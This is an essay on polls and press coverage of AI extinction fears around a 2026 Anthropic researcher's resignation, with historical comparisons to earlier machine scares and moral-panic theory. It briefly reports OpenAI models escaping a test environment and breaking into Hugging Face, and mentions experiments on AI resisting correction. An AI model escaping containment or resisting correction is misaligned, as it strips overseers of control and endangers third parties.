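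A balanced article could therefore leave readers less worried. That would depend on how good each side's arguments were and what readers already believed, so a single casual survey can't settle it. To find out what months of coverage do, researchers would have to send randomly chosen people different mixtures of warnings and replies every week, and keep questioning them after the messages stopped.

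## Worry, political priority and the reaction to a 2026 resignation

Pollsters have questioned Americans and Britons about AI through several years of warnings, though they can't control what people read for months at a time. They can also ask people to rank AI against prices, hospitals and other election issues, which few of the experiments on AI did.

### Expecting extinction and voting on something else

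*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two.

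By subtraction, about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and made AI a priority. So about 7 percent of those who expected extinction made AI a priority (2 of 27), compared with about 5 percent of other voters (4 of 73). Rounding could move these rates by a few points, but voters who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly more likely than others to treat it as an election issue.

These voters may still care about AI. Someone who can name only two issues may pick rent and health care because those bills arrive this month. Others may see no difference between the parties on AI, or doubt that any government could stop it. Some may have said "likely" without thinking about what it would mean. The poll can't separate these explanations, and anyone who wanted to make AI an election issue would need to respond to each one differently.

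In Britain, too, AI competes for public attention with issues that most people consider important. When the government's statistics office, ONS (2026), asked in June about the important issues facing the country, 88 percent of respondents named the cost of living, 78 percent the health service and 70 percent the economy.

People also tend to expect AI to harm society more than it harms them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey of 1,110 adults from the end of 2024, in which 72 percent were not worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Respondents were more likely to expect bad effects on society and the economy than on their own lives. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, found a similar gap in a Fox News poll in April. Voters who thought AI hurt outnumbered those who thought it helped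 by 50 points on privacy and 35 points on job creation, but by only 5 points on people's daily lives.

### Opinion before September 2026

Concern about AI was already high, and by some measures rising, before the events of September. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report the latest results from the Pew Research Center, which has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and was 50 percent in 2025. In the survey of 22–28 June 2026, concern among young adults was still rising, their excitement had fallen, and worry about job losses was increasing.

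YouGov, a polling company, asks more directly about extinction. In the survey from the end of 2024, 36 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In June 2025, 43 percent were concerned when asked much the same question. Milder feelings changed less. YouGov (2026) let people choose several words for their feelings about advances in AI. In that survey, which ended on 2 April, 54 percent chose "cautious", compared with 53 percent at the end of 2024, and 47 percent chose "concerned".

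Support for regulation was also widespread by then. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 Americans in February and March and found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans held this view. Only 17 percent expected AI to be good for the country over the next decade, and 42 percent expected it to be bad. Because the public was already worried, any poll taken in the autumn has to be compared with these results.

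### Seven posts and the replies

On the evening of 8 September, Californian time, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic. In seven posts, he argued that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself. He said Anthropic understood the stakes but felt it had to get there first because it believed nobody else would act responsibly. He also wrote that executives admitted fears in private that they toned down for the press.

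Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of a race, but didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI follow human intentions, replied within a day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for controlling AI more capable than people. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) also reported that he considered the risk from current models low. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account.

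Anthropic was more guarded. According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, the company told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the most advanced AI to develop at a controlled pace. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

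Coxon and Amodei disagreed about what to do. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. paddo concludes that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing and that his agreement changed nothing. Amodei had already signed an open letter in July asking Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, so his agreement wasn't a sudden change of view.

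Coxon gave interviews almost immediately. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of its shares, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising its value. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure would lead it to cut corners. Comic Sands' *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) used a picture from his CNN appearance on *Anderson Cooper 360*. The singer Sheryl Crow also told her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

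*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how politicians responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already promoting a bill to suspend AI development until a federal regulator existed. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of models that escape control.

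Sceptics disliked both the message and the way it spread. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had shared no emails, screenshots or examples of negligence, and had suggested no legislation. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Others noticed that The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post. Serazio thought the warning worked as a sales pitch, whatever its author intended.

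The complaint about evidence is fair. Hubinger's agreement shows that a senior colleague shares the fear, but outsiders cannot check a personal estimate. The complaint about legislation is weaker, since a temporary ban would need a law or something close to one. Arranging an interview in advance is normal for anyone who wants publicity, and OpenAI did much the same with GPT-2.

### Five headlines

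Readers who saw only a headline could come away with very different ideas of what had happened.

| Headline | Problem | Coxon's role |
|---|---|---|
| "'They're playing with our lives': AI researcher quits Anthropic" (The Straits Times) | Reckless companies | Accuser |
| "Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company" (Mills) | Something worth a financial sacrifice to expose | Witness |
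| A long headline ending "In Alarming Rant" (Comic Sands) | Possible death by 2030, and an outburst about it | Overwrought employee |
| "What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw" (The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*) | A secret inside the company | Prophet |
| "I don't believe AI will kill us all" (Tenbarge) | Panic, from which billionaires profit, according to the subtitle | None |

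"Whistleblower" usually means someone who exposes wrongdoing, but Coxon had told the same reporter that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety in this way. "Doomsayer" fits him no better, since he thought the word "doom" was "kind of silly". The Straits Times misquoted Coxon in its headline, changing "gambling" to "playing", although the article gives his original wording further down. "Gambling" suggests that the companies know the odds and accept them, whereas "playing" suggests that they aren't serious.

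Three of the five headlines use the lone-authority frame. In the Axios headline his sacrifice makes him more believable, while "rant" makes him less so. None uses the rebellion frame, so a warning of extinction evidently didn't need it to get into the news. Because the five were chosen for their differences, they can't show which treatment was most common.

All five also leave out a remedy. Forlini's headline was about the same gap in what Coxon said, but a reader of the others would not learn that he had mentioned a ban.

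### Why this warning spread

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint about safety, his post got about 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so 169 million views doesn't mean 169 million people read it, but the difference is too large to result only from how X counts views.

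paddo thinks the replies made the difference, because earlier resignations had met with silence from inside the companies. Once Hubinger had agreed and given a number, readers could no longer dismiss Coxon as one disappointed employee. This probably helped, although the post was already getting attention from the Wall Street Journal story and from accounts that follow AI policy.

Another explanation is that the public had just seen an example of the danger. In July, news broke that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Forlini thinks the incident made the danger feel real, and adds that people were already anxious about data centres and jobs. The Engagious focus groups' reactions fit this explanation.

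Neither explanation is quite enough by itself. The July letter came after the escape, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders. Yet according to Lichtenberg, no earlier episode produced as immediate a response from both parties as Coxon's resignation. A letter that seeks support for "deliberately pacing" AI development is harder to retell than a story about a young man who quits and says his colleagues think their work could kill everyone.

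Luck probably also played a part. A post that many people share early reaches more people who can share it, so small differences at the start can become large. If each person who saw a post brought in 1.2 new viewers on average, then after ten rounds of sharing the newest group of viewers would be about six times as large as the original group. At 1.5, it would be about 58 times as large. Two posts with fairly similar appeal could therefore reach audiences of very different sizes.

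Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argues that the message was old but people had become "far more afraid". The number of views doesn't prove this, because people also share posts they find ridiculous or want to argue with. Surveys are better evidence of fear, although not all of the ones that followed measured it.

### The polls that followed

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 Americans online for Politico on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent moderate.

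These add up to 63 percent. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described this total as fear, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, went further. But the question was about the size of a risk, and people can call a risk moderate without being frightened. Only 37 percent chose one of the top two answers, so there was no majority even for a "significant" risk.

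In the same poll, 48 percent said that AI was already good enough and that its development should pause to reduce the risks. Another 31 percent wanted development to continue because of the benefits.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. According to its headline, they wanted to slow development but not stop it. Americans were also hopeful about scientific advances from AI, though pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

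On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned, and 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The headline used the combined figure of 73 percent. Eighty-six percent wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

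The CBS and Quinnipiac polls both suggest that far more people want a slowdown than a halt. The Politico poll's result looks different partly because its two main options were a pause and continued development, so people who wanted a slowdown had to pick one of those or neither.

Quinnipiac also repeated a question it had asked six months earlier, in March. Fifty-three percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34 percent thought the opposite, little changed from March even after the escape, Coxon's resignation and three weeks of coverage. People may have become more worried about humanity's survival during those months, but the 73 percent figure isn't evidence of a rise without an earlier result for the same question.

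When respondents were asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73 percent who were concerned about survival may therefore have had misuse in mind, such as a government or terrorist using AI to make a weapon. Coxon's warning was mostly about AI that its makers can't control. A headline that presents the 73 percent as agreeing with him would confuse the fear of misuse with the fear of losing control, as news reports often do.

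### "Concerned", "likely" and "realistic"

The Argument's 27 percent from June and the 73 percent from September came from very different questions, and earlier surveys had already produced totals across most of that range. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that fear of extinction almost tripled.

In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of extinction, and 44 percent called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70 percent for nuclear weapons and 25 percent for an alien invasion. The order of the nine threats changed somewhat when YouGov asked about concern instead of likelihood. In another survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI, and 41 percent were concerned that it would end the human race. In a British YouGov survey of 1,287 adults, 75 percent were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity.

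| What people had to judge | Who answered | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to make humanity extinct | US voters, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | Americans, late 2024 | 36% |
| Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | Americans | 41% |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | Americans, 2023 | 44% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Americans, September 2026 | 63% |
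| Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | Americans, September 2026 | 73% |
| Concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity | Britons | 75% |

The highest totals come from questions with the most cautious wording. Respondents who think the danger may never arrive can still agree with "could potentially threaten", but not with "will end the human race".

Wording can greatly change how many people appear to be worried about AI. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 25 put the chance of extinction from AI at zero, 45 put it at 5 percent, 20 at 30 percent and 10 at 60 percent. If "likely" means more than half, only 10 people call extinction likely. If a moderate risk means 30 percent or more, 30 people see at least a moderate risk. As many as 75 could reasonably say they are concerned that it might happen. A newspaper could report any of these three figures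 for the same set of opinions.

YouGov used another wording on 10 September 2026, when it asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). A person who puts the chance at 5 percent could honestly call it realistic because it might happen, or unrealistic because it probably won't.

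Asking the same questions each year avoids this problem. After the Center for AI Safety published its statement in 2023, YouGov found that the share of Britons who named AI as one of the top threats to human survival had risen by 10 points in a year, though it was still far below the 55 percent who named nuclear war. The share who wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose by 20 points, to 64 percent. But people were no more likely than before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime, and only about one in ten did. So the warnings may have changed what people thought would cause a catastrophe, and what they wanted the government to do, without making them more likely to expect one.

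Warnings about AI filled the front pages in November 2023, when the British government held its AI summit. Even then, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, only 18 percent of Britons thought first of risks to human survival when AI came up, while half thought of everyday matters such as jobs. An earlier survey had found essentially the same answers.

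### Trust in the people who warn

In the Quinnipiac University Poll in September, 45 percent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and 29 percent did not trust them much. Only 3 percent trusted them a lot.

About half of the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction genuinely believed it, while 26 percent thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. The earlier result therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of Americans accepted the advertising argument, because the questions measure different things. Someone can believe that a driver is sincerely worried about the brakes and still not want to get into the car.

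Distrust could even make a warning more alarming. An admission that a serious danger exists might worry people more if they don't trust the companies to deal with it. Pollsters could examine this by reporting concern separately for people who trust the companies and people who don't, although worry may also have caused some of the distrust.

### Liberals and conservatives

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives in the United States were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. By 2026, 61 percent of liberals were concerned, compared with 44 percent of conservatives.

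If liberals make up about a quarter of American adults, a 19-point rise among them adds nearly 5 points to the national total. A headline that Americans are more worried could therefore be accurate even if conservatives' level of worry hasn't changed.

Other September polls show the same divide, but its size depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. The gap was wider on pausing development, which 58 percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters supported. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, found that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The parties seem to differ most in how many of their supporters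 are very worried.

A Clearer Thinking survey, however, found no statistically significant effect of politics on overall concern, which combined answers about 16 worries, from inequality to the suffering of AI systems. People's backgrounds together explained only 8 percent of the differences in concern. An overall score could hide a political divide over extinction if conservatives worry more about something else on the list, so this finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier one.

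The news people read doesn't seem to explain the divide well. Allaham and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2024, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in a slightly larger share of their articles about AI's harms than left-wing outlets did. If exposure to the subject were enough to cause concern, conservatives should have become at least as worried as liberals. But right-wing outlets may have treated the subject differently, and the count ended before the change of government in January 2025.

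Cues from politicians may matter more. President Trump has dismissed warnings of extinction and presented AI as an economic priority. Some conservatives may have taken their view from him, and some liberals may have become more worried because he was in charge. This would explain why conservative opinion stayed flat during three years of increasingly prominent warnings. But a senator as conservative as Cruz was publicly alarmed by Coxon's posts, and a majority of Trump's voters still saw at least a moderate risk, so the parties had not settled into opposite positions.

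People can also change what they call themselves. If some worried moderates began calling themselves liberals after 2023, concern among liberals would rise even if nobody became more worried. YouGov would have to survey the same people again to rule this out.

### How much can framing explain?

The September polls don't show how much of the public's concern came from the way journalists framed Coxon's resignation. People who answered Politico's questions on 13–15 September might have read his posts or Amodei's essay, or seen Amodei's interview on CNN. Sam Altman had also just told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns.

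Much of this was new information, and so were the break-in at Hugging Face and Hubinger's estimate. Worry that came from learning these facts was not a framing effect.

Concern had also been growing before September. The longer rise among liberals began well before Coxon became publicly known, and YouGov's national figure for fear of extinction rose by about 7 points between the end of 2024 and June 2025. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* links its results to a week of warnings, but a poll taken that week would also reflect any rise already under way.

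No comparable group of Americans went through September without the story. A survey that happened to be in progress on 8 September would be a partial substitute. If it reached 1,000 people on the two days before the posts and another 1,000 on the two days after, with the same questions and methods, most long-term causes would be the same for both groups. A difference in their answers would be good evidence that the episode as a whole had an effect, but it wouldn't separate the effect of Coxon's claims from the effect of the headlines above them.

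To do that, a researcher could put different headlines on the same factual account of Coxon's resignation and randomly assign readers to see one of them. One headline would use the word "whistleblower", another would use "doomsayer" and a third would state only that a researcher had resigned. Earlier experiments suggest that the word could matter a little. It is harder to guess whether it would affect belief in the danger or only trust in Coxon.

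The volume of coverage may have affected the public more than its wording. Crow's followers and the arts reporter who asked Forlini about the "impending AI apocalypse" had learned that many people were discussing the subject, and they probably gave little thought to how it was framed. That is closer to agenda-setting. If volume did matter more, the clearest effect should have been on the priority people gave the subject, which the September figures don't measure.

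### October and November

Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported on 8 October, a month after the resignation, that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". The poll was by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. The result fits with the support for a slowdown in September, but it doesn't establish that fear of extinction had lasted, since people can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, schools or electricity bills.

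On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) returned to a general question about society. The question is useful for tracking the public mood over several years. But someone who stopped worrying about extinction in October could still expect AI to be bad for society, so the answers can't show whether September's alarm faded.

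It is also unclear whether AI became a higher priority for voters. The Argument's June poll had shown that voters can worry about AI, consider it a large risk and support slowing it down, yet still rank it near the bottom of their priorities. Even if the share of voters who put AI in their top two had doubled after Coxon's resignation, it would have reached only 12 percent.

A second poll of the same size, using the same question, could reliably detect a rise from 6 to 8 percent, since the margin of error on a figure of 6 percent is about 0.85 points with 3,008 respondents. Repeating the question several times would be best, because a rise that lasted two weeks would matter much less to a politician than one that lasted until the next election.

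## How past reactions compare with present ones

Most of the earlier cases have no polls comparable to those of 2026. George Gallup began regular national polling in 1935, three years after the Alpha story and 72 years after Butler's letter to The Press, so nearly everything we know about the reactions to both comes from newspapers, whose readers may not have agreed with the editors. In the table, "no opinion data" marks periods with no known survey of what the public thought of the warnings.

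| | 1863 | 1932 | 1946–1960 | 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Samuel Butler, under a pen name | Newspaper writers retelling the Alpha story | Norbert Wiener, a mathematician | AI researchers, company heads, staff who resigned |
| What machines could do | Drive ships and trains, keep time | Run production lines, perform simple tricks on stage | Calculate a shell's path, beat their programmers at checkers | Hold conversations, write software, break into computer systems |
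| Dominant frame | Machines as a rival species | Rebellion | Electronic brain, then a quarrel between experts | Several compete, with lone authority common |
| Main rebuttal | Machines are extra limbs, not creatures | Machines create jobs | Machines do only what people tell them | Warnings are advertising or a distraction |
| Evidence on the public | No opinion data | No opinion data | No opinion data; Lee's survey came in 1963 | Regular polls show wide concern but low priority |
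| Political result | None known | None known | Testimony to Congress about jobs, no known law on control | A summit and some safety laws, but no halt |

The frames in the first three columns come from surviving articles and headlines, not from counts. The closest thing to an opinion figure for the 1930s is the share of jobless Americans who, by Gizmodo's account, blamed automation, but this doesn't measure opinion about robots turning on people.

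### What recurs

Writers invoked Frankenstein in a 1932 Louisiana editorial about robots, in praise of ENIAC in 1946, and in an Oklahoma headline about the perceptron. By 2023, headline writers were also invoking the Terminator. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the press covers technology, quotes one headline about "Evil Superhuman AI Robots" in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*.

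People who warn about machines have also been ridiculed, though for opposite faults. In 1950 The Saturday Evening Post made fun of Wiener for being terrified. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, finds today's safety researchers unconvincing because they are so calm. They write about the end of humanity in "precise, guarded, clinical terms", whereas most people who believed it was near would be beside themselves. When Wennerberg asked at a book talk why opponents of data centres and people who fear extinction don't work together, the audience laughed. Listeners seem able to dismiss an expert as unstable for being frightened or insincere for being calm, without considering the reasons for the warning.

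Critics still describe the fear as an illness, as Asimov and Samuel did. Weiss-Blatt calls the reaction of 2023 "mass hysteria".

Since at least 1932, people have feared both a machine takeover and losing their jobs to machines. Economists between the wars called the job losses "technological unemployment", and musicians became a visible example when recorded sound replaced them, according to Pessimists Archive. Henry Ford responded in The New York Times that machines created 100 new jobs for every one they took, and cited his own company as proof. But his company's growth didn't show what happened to the people who made carriages. The dispute continues today, with AI companies making Ford's argument.

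It is harder now to reassure people that machines only obey. Hartree and Samuel could say so because a programmer had written every instruction. A modern language model learns most of its behaviour from huge amounts of text, and its makers discover many of its abilities by testing it. The reassurance today is that people can always switch the system off. Wiener pointed out that this helps only if they notice in time that they should.

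### What is new

In the 1950s, computer companies reassured the public, while the best-known warnings came from Norbert Wiener, a professor who had no computers to sell. Now the heads of the leading AI companies warn of extinction themselves. This lets critics dismiss the warnings as advertising, which they had no reason to do with Butler or Wiener. But it also makes it harder to attribute the fear to people who don't understand the technology.

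Warnings also spread differently now. Butler probably wrote the known sequels to his 1863 letter himself, while Coxon's posts on X drew replies from colleagues, senators and his former chief executive within a week.

Some warnings now also come with dates and probabilities, which Butler did not give. Wennerberg describes a November 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group, that an AI able to match the staff of an AI laboratory will arrive in 2027 if development continues on its present path. In response, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that AI will make normal life impossible within a year at "maybe 20%". If normal life is still possible in November 2027, that won't prove him wrong, because he thought that outcome more likely. But if several people make many such estimates, readers can eventually learn whose estimates to trust.

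### The false-alarm argument

The long history of fear about machines leads some commentators to a simple conclusion:

1. People have often feared that a new technology would bring disaster.
2. Their fears proved false or greatly exaggerated.
3. Warnings about AI resemble those fears.
4. Warnings about AI are therefore probably false or greatly exaggerated.

Few have made this case as persistently as Pessimists Archive. Its founder, Louis Anslow, appears in Rational Optimist Society's *New Podcast*, which likens the panic over AI to earlier ones over the Walkman, coffee and chess, but also promises to discuss one fear about AI that deserves serious attention.

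*Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (McKenzie, 2023) makes the most forceful comparison. Published two days after the March 2023 letter that asked for a pause, it compares Eliezer Yudkowsky with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose book *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass famine. The world's population has since grown from 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, but the catastrophe Ehrlich expected never came, because farming improved faster than the population grew. McKenzie adds that governments did terrible things in response to the idea of overpopulation, including forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. This is a good reason to examine even well-meant warnings carefully before acting on them.

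Weiss-Blatt's version depends less on history. She argues that a small network of donors and activists, mostly from the rationalist and effective altruism movements, paid for and promoted the idea that AI will kill everyone, and that journalists seldom mention this. She also shows why editors might cooperate, citing a Guardian journalist who wrote that an article on the worst outcomes of AI had five times as many readers as one on the best outcomes. Her evidence helps explain why the warnings became prominent, but as with the advertising argument, the source of the money doesn't settle whether they are sound.

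### What makes a moral panic

The phrase "AI panic" draws on an older idea from sociology. In the early 1960s, British newspapers reported fights at seaside resorts between two groups of teenagers, Mods and Rockers, as a threat to the nation. The sociologist Stanley Cohen studied this reaction and called it a moral panic. In his account, the press stereotypes a group as a threat; editors, bishops and politicians condemn it; experts propose solutions; and the problem then fades or gets worse. He called groups cast in this role "folk devils".

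Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, explains five criteria that Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed in 1994:

- Concern: people become more worried about a group's behaviour.
- Hostility: they treat the group as an enemy.
- Consensus: they widely agree that the threat is real and that the group is to blame.
- Disproportion: their concern exceeds the actual harm.
- Volatility: the panic erupts suddenly and soon subsides.

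The reaction to AI clearly meets the criterion of concern, since most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned. It partly meets the criterion of hostility, since many distrust AI companies. But Mods and Rockers could hardly answer the newspapers, whereas the heads of AI companies appear on television and often agree with the warning. Consensus is weak, because voters and experts are divided. Attention is volatile, but Pew's measure of concern about AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

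Whether the fear of AI is a moral panic depends on whether it is out of proportion to the danger. If AI has a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction, the public is probably not worried enough, and if the chance is one in a billion, even mild worry is excessive. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, notes that disputes about proportion are hard to resolve when people are judging a potential threat instead of counting crimes. Calling the fear of AI a moral panic assumes that the danger is small, so the label can't be evidence that it is.

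Garland also points out that people seldom use the term "moral panic" for fears they share. The historian Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to show that child pornography on the internet was another exaggerated menace, but concluded from the evidence that it was a real and neglected problem.

A panic can also exaggerate a real danger. In the 1980s, American campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children went missing every year. Congress passed two laws after a stranger abducted and murdered a boy in Florida. Reporters later attacked the campaign's figures, and the problem was smaller than campaigners had claimed. A warning about AI could likewise be right that people may lose control of a system but give far too high an estimate of the chance of extinction. The episode also shows that a new law is poor evidence that the warning behind it was accurate.

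The study of panics also gives the advertising argument some support. Garland cites research on record producers who tried to provoke outrage about drugs at Acid House parties because the outrage was free publicity. Alarm can evidently sell a product, although a teenager who buys a record to annoy adults has a different motive from someone who buys software for an office.

### A test in the Netherlands

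In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) looked for a panic about ChatGPT while one might have been starting. They expected one partly because of the psychologist Amy Orben's theory that such panics repeat in a cycle. In this cycle, the public becomes alarmed about a new technology, politicians ask scientists to investigate, and the scientists start again without using what they learned from the previous technology. By then, a newer technology is causing alarm.

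The researchers surveyed Dutch adults several times between January and October 2023 and analysed 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from Dutch news outlets over the same months. Nearly 90 percent of the participants had heard of ChatGPT by the end. But coverage rose briefly and then declined, and its tone didn't become more negative. Participants came to expect a slightly smaller and slightly more positive effect on society.

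Reading the news helped people find out that ChatGPT existed. The statistical model predicted that, among people who hadn't heard of it, 54 percent of those with high exposure to coverage would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45 percent of those with low exposure. But people whose usual newspapers were more negative about ChatGPT didn't become detectably more negative about it.

These months included the letter asking for a pause and the statement on extinction, so the result counts against the claim that the warnings of 2023 caused general hysteria. But it doesn't show how people reacted to the warnings. The survey asked about ChatGPT, and the program that measured tone scored only sentences that named it, so a prediction of human extinction in a sentence that didn't mention ChatGPT wouldn't have affected an article's score. The participants also came from an online panel,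 whose members may be unusually comfortable with technology.

Dubèl and colleagues suggest that a panic might come later, once children use chatbots more, because earlier panics were often about the young. American states have since passed laws to protect children from companion chatbots. These laws are consistent with the prediction, but they could also be a reasonable response to reports of teenagers' suicides.

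### Were the earlier warnings wrong?

The false-alarm argument depends on past warnings that made a similar claim and turned out to be false. Fewer of the famous warnings meet both conditions than it first appears.

Butler described people gradually losing control of machines, but later said he had done so for fun. The story of Alpha was a false news report rather than a forecast. Many people who feared for their jobs in the 1930s, like the musicians, were right about their own trade, but any who expected permanent mass unemployment were wrong. None of these people predicted that a machine more capable than humans would wipe out humanity.

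Wiener came closest to today's warnings, but his main claim was conditional. He warned that the result may be disastrous if people give a machine the wrong purpose and can't interfere in time. He also made some forecasts, such as his date for automatic factories, and those can turn out to be wrong. But years without a disaster don't by themselves disprove a conditional warning, because its conditions may not have been met.

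Something like Wiener's bottle factory has happened on a small scale. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, before its staff could work out what was wrong. The program had no will and followed its instructions, and people could have stopped it at any moment. Wiener was right that a machine can do harm in this way, but this doesn't show that he was right about nuclear war.

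One weakness of conditional warnings is that nothing may ever count against them. McKenzie quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world must continue before someone admits that the reason for expecting its end was wrong. That is a fair question for anyone who gives a date. Yudkowsky once said that children conceived in 2022 had only a "fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which most of them will start in 2028. For a conditional warning, it is better to ask which of its steps can be tested now, such as whether AI systems resist correction in experiments.

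Some warnings come to look false because people acted on them. For example, governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and someone who remembered only the alarm and that no catastrophe followed might conclude that scientists had exaggerated. Hardly anyone acted on the early warnings about machines, so this cannot explain why any of them look false.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

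Scott Alexander, who himself worries about AI, argues on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, against using past false alarms to dismiss warnings about it. He writes that one mistaken fear of coffee shows only that people sometimes worry for nothing, which everyone already knew. People have also worried too little, as they did about tobacco and lead in petrol. A list of false alarms would be informative only if its author had picked past warnings without knowing how they turned out. If 900 of 1,000 warnings had proved true, a critic could still fill a website with the other 100.

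One mistaken fear in the past doesn't make superintelligent AI safe, and Alexander faults his own side for also arguing from a single mistake. Stuart Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, but Rutherford's mistake doesn't make superintelligent AI any more likely.

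The answer changes greatly with the group of warnings that someone chooses.

| Comparison | Record | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Scares about coffee, chess and the Walkman | Mostly false | Collectors choose them because they were false |
| Tobacco, leaded petrol | True, and people acted late | Critics choose them because they were true |
| Supposed false alarms about health and the environment | About a third real, a third unsettled | Mostly ordinary hazards that scientists can measure |
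| Dated predictions of the end of the world | More than 200, all failed | Nobody could survive to record a correct prediction of extinction |

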